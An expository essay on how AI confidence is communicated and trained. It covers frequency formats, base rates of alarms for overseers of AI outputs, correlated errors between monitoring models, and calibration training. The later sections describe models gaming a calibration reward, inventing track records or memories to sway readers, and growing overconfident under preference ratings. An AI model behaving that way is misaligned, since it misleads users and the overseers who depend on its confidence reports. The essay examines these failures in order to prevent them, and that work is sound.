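No published trial appears to compare a frequency with a percentage for a language model's confidence in its own answers. Cao and colleagues used an image classifier, and Zukerman and Maruf used a decision tree, a simple program that sorts people by a series of questions. Other experiments tested displays that don't use frequencies. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, for example, compares decimal numbers with traffic-light colours among 104 people who answered customers' emails. The display affected how well they did when the system made mistakes.

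A useful trial would keep the answer and the number the same and change one thing at a time. Its versions could include:

- "There is a 70% chance that this answer is right."
- "70% of answers like this one are right."
- "70 in 100 answers like this one are right."
- "People have checked 200 answers like this one, and 140 were right."

Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of naming a group, and comparing the second with the third would show the effect of the number format alone. The fourth version adds the size of the record. Participants would first say how likely they thought the answer was to be right, then decide whether to check it at a small cost, like the traveller deciding whether to call the bus company.

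If the number format had as small an effect as high versus low confidence did in Warren's experiment, and each participant judged one answer, such a trial would need nearly 600 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

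## What overseers need to know about alarms and long reports

An overseer interpreting an alarm about an AI system's output faces the same problem as a woman interpreting a positive mammogram, so natural frequencies in the strict sense can help the overseer too.

Suppose 100 of an AI system's 100,000 outputs are faulty. A detector catches 90 of the faulty outputs and also flags 1% of the 99,900 sound ones, which adds 999 false alarms.

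| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The overseer receives 1,089 alarms, of which 90, about 8%, are correct. She will examine about 12 alarms for each fault she finds, and 10 faults will trigger no alarm.

People who receive mostly false alarms tend to respond slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Ignoring these alarms could be a serious mistake, because an alarm raises the chance of a fault from 0.1% to 8%. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of novices working with software that searches for mines, suggests that operators might rely on such software more appropriately if they knew its positive predictive value instead of its error rates, but leaves this for future work.

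### Teaching analysts to draw trees

Professionals, like students, can learn to work out such counts themselves. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave a short lesson to 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school. Most saw an example about a test for detecting insurgents. The lesson showed how to draw a tree that divides people into insurgents and others, then divides each branch by test result.

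Before and after the lesson, the trainees solved eight problems about a stranger who belonged to either Group A or Group B. They stated the probability of each group, then chose a group. The share of trainees whose two probabilities always added up to 100%, as they should, rose from 54% to 83%. The share who always chose the group they had rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%. Their probabilities also moved closer to the correct ones.

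Mandel had no untaught comparison group, so practice may explain part of the gain. The second test came straight after the lesson. The two groups in each problem were also equally common, so the results don't show whether the trainees could handle rare faults, where the base rate matters most.

Professional experience may reduce the benefit of natural frequencies. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* (Mandel and Navarrete, 2015) describes a study in which inexperienced business students gained more from them than experienced managers did. Training also does not replace a good display. In *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, students spent an hour learning to translate probabilities into natural frequencies. After the training, they did no better on problems stated in probabilities than they had done before it on problems stated in natural frequencies. A monitoring tool should therefore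 show natural frequencies even if its users know how to derive them.

### Adding a second check

Suppose a second detector, with the same error rates, examines every output that the first one flags, and the overseer sees only the outputs that both flag. If their errors are independent, the second detector flags 81 of the 90 faulty outputs and about 10 of the 999 sound ones. The overseer then sees about 91 alarms, and 89% of them are correct, but the number of missed faults rises from 10 to 19.

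The trial by Schulz and colleagues showed that few people can work this out unaided. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* reports two experiments in which at most 13% of participants solved any version stated in probabilities, with or without a tree diagram. Natural-frequency trees helped substantially, and highlighting the two relevant branches helped further. For an alarm that has passed both checks, those branches are the ones showing 81 and 10.

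The 89% depends heavily on independence. Two detectors trained on similar data may both flag the same unusual but harmless outputs. If each flags a share *p* of the sound outputs, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both flag a share *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, *ρ* is roughly the share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats. With the same correlation for missed faults, the results per 100,000 outputs are:

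| Correlation between errors | Faulty outputs both flag | Sound outputs both flag | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| 0.07 | 82 | 79 | 51% |
| 0.21 | 83 | 218 | 28% |
| 0.56 | 86 | 564 | 13% |
| 1 (identical) | 90 | 999 | 8% |

The three middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which asked language models to pick the better of two responses. Five small open models, each prompted in two ways, had an average error correlation of 0.21. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it was 0.56. Each of these three was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Picking the better response is a different task from detecting faults, so real detectors may have higher or lower correlations.

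Buying the second check from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Gemini models did with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models, whoever developed them. The 0.07 is the average correlation between a leading model and a small one, but such a pair would do worse than the table suggests because small models make many more mistakes of their own. A check that uses different evidence, such as running a program instead of having another model read it, is more likely to be independent.

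### A fact-checker with audited alarms

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) provides these counts for a real detector. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim with passages from European guidelines. The researchers ran the check with four ways of searching the guidelines, three times each, and audited all 606 alarms by hand. A doctor also reviewed 100 of the accepted claims without knowing the models' verdicts, which gave an estimate for the rest of the accepted claims.

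| | Wrong | Not wrong by the audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 284 | 322 | 606 |
| Accepted | about 452 | about 13,822 | 14,274 |

By these counts, the detector flagged about 2% of the claims that were not wrong, yet 53% of its alarms were false. Most of the falsely flagged claims agreed with the guidelines, and the rest followed another source or a different edition. The detector caught about 39% of the wrong claims, but this figure is rough because it may have accepted anywhere from 95 to 963 wrong claims.

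The share of correct alarms also depends on whether repeats are counted. The 606 alarms include many repeats of the same claim across searches and runs. Of all the alarms, 47% flagged a wrong claim, but 59 of the 160 distinct flagged claims, or 37%, were wrong.

Masimov and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 re-examine every alarm. It upheld 383, of which 234 were correct, so the share of correct alarms rose only from 47% to 61%. On a sample of 300 accepted claims, GPT-5.4 had rejected 11, or about 4%. If it had rejected the 322 wrongly flagged claims at that rate, about 12 false alarms would have remained, and 95% of all remaining alarms would have been correct. Instead, 149 false alarms remained, probably in large part because both models had read the same passages with the same instructions.

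Disagreement between the two models helped locate errors, though. The doctor found errors in 3 of the 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 rejected, compared with 2 of the 89 others she reviewed. Eleven claims are too few for a precise error rate, but the results suggest that an overseer with limited time should check disputed claims as well as flagged ones.

False alarms wasted time and also introduced errors, because the system automatically rewrote the claims it flagged. Of the 49 real errors still flagged in the final answers, 17 came from rewriting.

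### Error rates in tests and in use

The developer of a detector can measure its error rates on a test set, but the overseer also needs the base rate in her own work, which may be unknown. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of models that try to predict unethical behaviour before it happens, assumes a base rate of 8%. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of the unethical cases and at least 70% of its alarms are correct. In 100,000 cases, 8,000 of them unethical, a monitor that barely met both conditions would raise 6,000 correct alarms and about 2,570 false ones. If only 100 cases were unethical, the same error rates would produce 75 correct alarms and about 2,790 false ones, so fewer than 3% of alarms would be correct.

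Improving the monitored system has the same effect. If a new model halves the number of faulty outputs in the first example from 100 to 50, the share of correct alarms falls from 8% to 4%, even though the detector has not changed. The printed counts would then be out of date.

Errors can also be far more common in test sets than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports factual errors in conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes, and states that the rates in production should be much lower. An overseer who used the test set's error rate as her base rate would trust alarms too much.

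The detector's own error rates may change too, as tests of software that detects AI-written text show. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three such detectors. One of them, Originality.ai, flagged 19 of 495 passages by human authors. It missed only 1 of 297 AI passages written from a basic prompt, but 53 of 297 when the AI imitated a particular author. Suppose a teacher runs it on 1,000 essays:

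| AI-written essays | Style | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Plain | 100 | 35 | 74% |
| 100 | Imitation | 82 | 35 | 70% |
| 10 | Plain | 10 | 38 | 21% |
| 10 | Imitation | 8 | 38 | 17% |

In this example, the base rate matters far more than the style of the AI text. But the false-alarm rate is also uncertain. For fiction, Epoch AI counted 16 false alarms in 165 passages, or about 97 per 1,000. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) reported a rate equivalent to 2 or 3 per 1,000 for Originality.ai on excerpts from novels. They set the detector's threshold to the value that worked best on their own test texts, while Epoch AI used the default. The texts and probably the software versions also differed. Jabarian and Imas expected their results to change over time and recommended regular audits.

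The other two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged none of the 495 human passages. This excellent result is still compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of about 0.6%, or 6 students in 1,000. If only 10 of the 1,000 essays were AI-written and a detector caught them all, 6 of the 16 accusations could be false.

An overseer can avoid some of these problems by checking a random sample of her own alarms. If 8 of 100 are correct, she has a rough estimate of the positive predictive value without needing the base rate or the test results. Missed faults are much harder to estimate this way. In the first example, 10 faults are spread over 98,911 outputs without an alarm, so a random sample of 1,000 of those outputs would contain no faults about nine times in ten.

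### Expected mistakes in a long report

Some overseers have to approve a long report in which no alarm has gone off. If the report makes 20 claims, each 95% likely to be right, the expected number of mistakes is the sum of the chances of error, 20 × 0.05 = 1. This holds whether or not the errors are independent.

The chance that the whole report is right does depend on independence. If the errors are independent, it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. But a report writer who misreads one source may get several claims wrong at once, and in the extreme case all 20 claims are right or wrong together. In 100 such reports, the possibilities include:

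| How the errors fall | Expected mistakes in 100 reports | Expected reports without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one in each report | 100 | 0 |
| Independently | 100 | 36 |
| All 20 claims right or wrong together | 100 | 95 |

"Expect about one mistake in these 20 claims" is therefore a safer statement than "there is a 36% chance that this report is entirely right". It is also a frequency with a clear reference class, the 20 claims in front of the overseer, who could check them all and count the mistakes. It is still a forecast, so its accuracy depends on the model's calibration. Even if errors are independent, a report has a 26% chance of containing two or more mistakes.

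Giving an overseer the expected number of errors in a report warns her against approving it unread, which putting "95%" beside each claim may not do. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, a figure for each argument led people to check less. If the errors are independent, she can't infer anything about the other claims from finding one mistake. If they tend to come from the same source, she should next check every claim that relies on that source.

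An error rate of 5% per claim is realistic for a recent model. OpenAI reported that 4.5% of the claims made by gpt-5-thinking, a model from 2025, were incorrect in ChatGPT conversations with web browsing enabled. In 100 responses, that is about 34 incorrect claims out of roughly 750. But only about 5 of the 100 responses contained a major incorrect claim, so an overseer also needs to know how serious the mistakes are likely to be.

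When claims have different confidence levels, the overseer's software can still estimate the number of mistakes by adding up the chances of error. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) includes an audit of 100 claims from biographies, of which 83 were right, 5 were wrong and 12 could not be decided. The average confidence was 91.9% for the right claims and 83.0% for the wrong ones. Across the 88 decided claims, the chances of error add up to between 7 and 8 expected mistakes, reasonably close to the actual 5. The individual figures were less reliable for finding the mistakes. One of the five wrong claims had a confidence of at least 90%, so an overseer who checked only the claims below that level would have missed it.

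## Scoring and training models on what readers understand

The traveller who sees "70%" beside a bus time, and the overseer who adds up the chances of error in a report, both depend on how a developer trained the model to express its confidence. The developer can aim for any of these:

- **Calibration:** the stated confidence matches how often such answers are right.
- **Faithfulness:** the words match the model's internal confidence, measured for example by how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.
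- **Reader accuracy:** the inferred probability matches how often such answers are right.

A model can achieve one of these and miss another. Suppose that 70 in 100 of a chatbot's answers to some type of question are right:

| What the chatbot achieves | Same answer on repeated attempts | Stated confidence | Inferred probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration and reader accuracy | 95% | 70% | 70% |
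| Faithfulness only | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Calibration and faithfulness | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| Reader accuracy only | 70% | 90% | 70% |

The chatbot in the first row has learned how often it is right on such questions, although it rarely changes its answer. The one in the last row exaggerates, which would mislead a new user, but its regular users have learned to discount what it tells them.

In its January 2026 constitution, which it uses in training, Anthropic asks its Claude models to be calibrated and transparent about their own confidence. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has included honesty and transparency among its five main values since October 2026. A model could follow such rules and still leave people with the wrong belief if they take an honest "70%" to mean 85%.

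### A score for the reader's belief

Suppose an answer is right with probability *p* and the reader infers probability *q*. Count the outcome as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and take the squared distance between *q* and the outcome. This error is (1 − *q*)² when the answer is right and *q*² when it is wrong, so on average it is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

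This is the Brier score from forecasting, applied to the probability the reader ends up with instead of the usual target, the probability a forecaster states.

If *p* is 0.7 and the reader infers 0.85, the expected error is 0.21 + 0.0225 = 0.2325. The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the answer itself, so no wording can reduce it, but a better format could remove the 0.0225 that miscommunication adds. Because the difference between *p* and the reader's estimate is squared, large misreadings matter much more than small ones. Inferring 0.75 adds only 0.0025 to the error, while inferring 0.95 adds 0.0625.

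The score also penalises disagreement among readers. If half of them infer 0.55 and the other half 0.85, their average is exactly right, but each reader is off by 0.15, so the penalty is again 0.0225. A word such as "probably" can therefore score badly even if readers interpret it correctly on average.

The harm from a misreading is not always proportional to this score. The traveller, whose threshold for skipping the call is about 92%, loses nothing by inferring 85% instead of 70%, but loses an extra minute on average by inferring 95% instead of 90%. Developers seldom know what each user has at stake, but if users' thresholds were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, their average loss would be proportional to (*q* − *p*)², so squared error is a sensible default.

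### Training the stated number

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state calibrated confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They sorted the questions into narrow types, such as adding numbers of a certain length, and measured how often GPT-3 was right on each type. They then trained it further on examples to give that success rate as its confidence.

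Some of what GPT-3 learned from training on addition and subtraction carried over to new questions, but not reliably. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its confidence was off by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 31 for a program that always states the same confidence. On multiplication and division, GPT-3 was off by 19 points and the program by only 8.5.

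This method can make a model calibrated without making it faithful. Lin and colleagues note that GPT-3 might give low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100" because it gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. They add that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it does not share. The method also does not involve readers. When the researchers used five labels instead of numbers, GPT-3 did slightly better with meaningless names than with words such as "lowest".

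Later researchers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and receives a reward for each. Developers commonly train reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as knowledge, and a confident error costs no more than an admission of ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared distance between the model's stated confidence and the outcome:

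| Answer | Stated confidence | Usual reward | Reward with the calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 70% | 1 | 0.91 |
| Wrong | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 70% | 0 | −0.49 |
| Wrong | 100% | 0 | −1 |

A model that states its true chance of success, *p*, earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. It therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating an honest confidence in it. Without the point for correctness, it would earn −*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 0 or 1. It could then get a perfect score by naming Berlin as the capital of France and stating 0% confidence.

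The choice of calibration score also matters. Under the log score, another common choice, the penalty for a confident error has no limit. If the log score replaced the squared distance, a model whose best answer was 30% likely to be right would earn about −0.31 on average for giving that answer and reporting its confidence honestly, but 0 for giving an answer it knew to be wrong and saying so.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets. The calibration error in their results is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers:

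| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the calibration score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated miscalibration on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. Just asking the normally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence helped much less, lowering the calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. But on unfamiliar questions, the model trained with the new reward still stated confidences that were off by 21 percentage points on average. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

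In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) question whether one reward can improve both accuracy and calibration. They argue that the changes to a model that improve its accuracy conflict with those that improve its calibration. Damani's proof can still be correct, because it describes the best possible result, while the conflict concerns the steps taken to reach it. Ma and colleagues train the two separately and report accuracy similar to that of ordinary training and better calibration than the other methods they tested.

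Models trained this way also use very few different numbers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that stated confidence levels stay bunched together throughout training, even when the reward penalises miscalibration. Even if such a model is calibrated, its confidence has limited ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper proposes a round of fine-tuning that teaches the model to state low confidence in its wrong answers, without teaching it to imitate the reasoning that led to them.

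*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) avoids the bunching by reading confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to a special pair of tokens, the units of text it produces, instead of having the model write a number. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written number but also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning. If software reads the confidence directly, the developer can decide separately whether users see it as a percentage, a frequency or a word.

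Calibration training can also change which mistakes a model states with high confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after such training, a model gave low confidence for most of its errors, while its reasoning stayed as accurate as before. Users are most likely to check these errors, provided they read the low number as a warning.

### Training words to match internal confidence

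Judging whether a response is faithful doesn't require knowing which answers are right. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) defines faithfulness claim by claim. For example, a chatbot might write that Barack Obama is an American politician, and then that it thinks he was born in 1961 but isn't sure. The response is faithful if the model's internal confidence is also high for the first claim and low for the second.

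The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between how certain each claim sounds and how confident the model is in it. If 7 of 10 repeated answers are consistent with a claim, the model's confidence in it is 0.7. If the model states that claim without hedging, the claim's certainty is rated 1.0, so the gap is 0.3 and the score is 0.7.

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trains a model on its own answers:

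1. The model answers each training question ten times.
2. For each answer, a program estimates how often the other answers contradict it.
3. A table converts the resulting confidence into a hedge, such as "likely" for 55% to 70% or "very likely" for 80% to 90%.
4. Another model works the hedge into the answer.
5. The original model trains on the rewritten answers, so that it later hedges in a single attempt.

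On a set of questions about people, films and similar topics, this raised the average faithfulness of the open model OLMo2 13B from 0.52 to 0.78. A score of 0.5 means the hedges are unrelated to the model's confidence. Prompting the original model to express uncertainty scored only 0.58. Accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%. A version that predicted a number instead of writing a hedge scored 0.81, so words were nearly as easy to learn as numbers.

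A faithful model, whose hedges match how consistently it gives an answer, can still be confidently wrong. If it gives the same false answer ten times out of ten, this method teaches it to call the answer certain. Faithful hedges can also be useless to a reader. Asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. For about a third of the test questions, its hedge was "impossible". These hedges reflected how seldom the model would repeat its answer, but anyone would read them as denials.

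The measurement also did not include ordinary readers' judgments. GPT-5 rated how certain each answer sounded, and the researchers checked its ratings against their own labels, which followed a published list of what expressions of certainty mean. With a similar type of prompt, Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5's ratings typically differed from ordinary people's by about 17 points on a 100-point scale. A model can therefore score well on faithfulness even if its answers sound more or less certain to people than they did to GPT-5.

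Reasoning models have an additional problem because their written reasoning contains many signs of doubt. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared two small open models with versions that other researchers had trained on long examples of reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the certainty expressed in Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's internal confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89, and its faithfulness dropped from 0.82 to 0.53. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed in the same direction.

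The trained models' reasoning contained more hesitation, self-questioning and self-correction, but their internal confidence was no lower. A phrase like "wait, let me check" may therefore not reflect real doubt. Gani and colleagues also tried prompts that had made ordinary models more faithful, but these made almost no difference to reasoning models.

Their study also casts doubt on the idea that a model has a single internal confidence. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the model's next tokens, from its internal activity, and by repeating each step of its reasoning. The certainty expressed in the reasoning correlated at 0.63 with the token measure, but at only 0.10 with the repetition measure. A developer who trains for faithfulness has to choose one of these measures, and the model may remain unfaithful by the others.

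### Rewarding text by what readers infer

Training a model for reader accuracy requires a reader, which can be a person or a program. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a second language model as a simulated listener. The model being trained, Mistral-7B, responded to each trivia question ten times. A program removed the answer itself from each response, and the listener judged from the remaining wording whether the response sounded convincing enough to accept.

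The researchers then trained Mistral-7B to prefer some of its responses to others. The best results were a right answer that the listener accepted and a wrong one that it rejected. A rejected right answer was worse, and an accepted wrong answer was worst of all. To see whether the effect carried over to people, they had five annotators judge answers to 100 questions and excluded those whose answers the annotators already knew:

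| | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 | 6 | 32 | 10 |
| After training | 30 | 7 | 17 | 24 |

People accepted 76% of the model's wrong answers before the training and 41% after it, and they accepted almost as many right answers as before. The experiment had only five annotators, but the difference is large. Their yes-or-no decisions do not show what probability each had in mind, so the experiment measures reliance more than belief.

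In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring readers' beliefs. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts. They applied a two-stage method to Llama 2 7B.

In the first, the model writes eight paragraphs on the same topic. Another model combines them into one, with confidence statements based on how many paragraphs make each claim. If seven of the eight name the same author, the summary might name that author with 90% confidence. The original model then trains on these summaries and learns to write such summaries in one attempt.

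In the second stage, the model writes a paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to assign a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, so it is −0.11 if that probability is 90% and −2.30 if it is 10%. This rewards the model for helping the reader towards the truth and penalizes it heavily for making the reader confident in something false.

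Band and colleagues then had people read paragraphs about 1,008 trivia questions and state how confident they were in the answer each paragraph suggested:

| Training | Answers that were right | Readers' calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| For factual accuracy only | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Confidence summaries | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Confidence summaries, then reader-based reward | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The model in the first row expressed no doubt, and readers believed it almost completely, so their error is the share of answers that were wrong. Most of the improvement came from the summaries, which gave the model a way to express uncertainty. The reader-based reward added a smaller improvement and slightly increased accuracy. The advantage of the full method over training for accuracy persisted on science questions and in biographies, which the researchers tested with simulated readers.

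These are the best results so far for training on readers' forecasts, but the people in the study did not read as users normally do. The researchers told them to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew, and many of the confidence statements were plain percentages. The researchers also dropped five of the 15 annotators because their answers agreed poorly with those of Claude 2, the type of model used as the simulated reader. Those five may have been careless, but some of them may have interpreted the hedges differently, which such a study needs to detect.

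### A model that chooses the format

Neither project compared percentages with frequencies. In principle, though, a developer could use the reader-based score to train a model to choose between them:

1. A program supplies *p*, the share of similar answers that have proved right.
2. The model chooses one of several approved sentences, such as "There is a 70% chance that this answer is right" or "About 70 in 100 answers like this one are right", and software inserts the number.
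3. A reader sees the answer and reports *q*, the probability that it is right.
4. The model receives −(*q* − *p*)² as its reward and gradually comes to choose the sentences that people read most accurately.

The possible gain from a better format is modest. If it reduced readers' misreading from 15 percentage points to 5, the expected error would fall by 0.02, from 0.2325 to 0.2125. Separating right answers from wrong ones can help more. If a chatbot that always wrote "70%" instead gave half of its answers at 98% and half at 42%, and stayed calibrated throughout, its expected error with perfect readers would fall from 0.21 to about 0.13, which is about four times the gain from the better format.

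Simulated readers make such training practical, but they may not share people's misreadings. In Band's study, human readers' confidence correlated at 0.63 with the simulated reader's, compared with 0.89 with other people's. A language model probably treats "70%" and "70 in 100" as the same number. Training with a simulated reader would then favor neither format, even if people read them differently. It might also reward phrases that people interpret differently than models do. The training needs at least some human readers, and developers should keep checking the simulated readers against them.

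Chatbot developers often train models on ratings of which answer people prefer. This is the wrong question to ask, because raters may prefer the answer that sounds sure. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite earlier work that blames such ratings for making models less calibrated, because the ratings penalise hedging. Studies of conversation cited by Ulmer and colleagues suggest that this preference is short-sighted, since confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility once they proved wrong, while speakers who had hedged kept more of their listeners' trust.

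*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), the earlier work, also measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "It is likely it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The rate was 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" but 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's", though most writers would treat those two phrases as equivalent. Each figure probably rests on only about 25 judgements, so part of that gap may be chance. A model rewarded for being relied on would learn to use the second phrase whether or not its answer was right. The reader-based score removes that incentive because it penalizes excessive confidence as much as excessive doubt.

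However, the score can reward false statements because it depends only on what the reader ends up believing. Suppose readers tend to infer a probability 15 points higher than the one they read. A model that is right 70% of the time could then earn a perfect score by writing "55%". A model could do equally well by inventing a track record. "I have been right 9 times in 10 on questions like this" may lead readers to correctly infer 90% even if nobody has ever graded such answers.

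Models already invent support of this kind. Before it was trained with the simulated listener, Mistral-7B explained its confidence about the date of the attack on Pearl Harbor by claiming to remember reading about it in school. To prevent invented records of past answers, the developer can let only software insert numbers, and allow a sentence about past answers only if the software finds graded ones. When there are none, the model should present its number as an estimate. After the training, Mistral-7B gave the right month for Pearl Harbor with 100% confidence and added "Duh." Fixed sentences also keep a model from swaying readers by tone in this way.

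A model that writes freely can also improve its score by claiming less. Band and colleagues think their model's biographies became more accurate partly because its claims became less precise. Writing that somebody was born in the 20th century is safer than writing that they were born in 1949, but a reader who needs the year learns less. Developers should therefore score the reader's answers to questions chosen in advance, so that the model gets a lower reward when vague writing leaves the reader uncertain.

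### Testing the trained model on people

A trial of this training could use the same design as a trial comparing percentages with frequencies. Only the sentence about confidence would vary, and each person would state a probability before deciding whether to pay to check the answer. One group of readers could see a standard percentage, another the format chosen by a model trained with simulated readers, and a third the format chosen by a model trained with people. The readers and questions should be new, because a model may have adapted to the ones it trained on. The researchers should not tell readers to take the sentences literally. They would compare the average reader-based score in each group and the money lost through wrong decisions.

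A trial needs far fewer answers if every group sees the same ones. Suppose all answers are 70% likely to be right, and readers infer 85% from one format and 75% from another. The difference in expected error is 0.02, but the score for a single answer varies much more than that depending on whether the answer is right. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about 3,000 answers per group if the groups saw different answers, but only about 165 if they saw the same ones, because most of this variation would cancel out. Real readers differ, so both numbers would be higher in practice, but a trial using the same answers would still need fewer.

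The researchers should not reveal which answers were right until the readers have finished a first set, because people who learn the outcomes may start to correct for a misleading format, as regular users of an exaggerating chatbot do. A second set, given after this feedback, would show whether the better format still helps people who have had a chance to learn or mainly helps first-time users.
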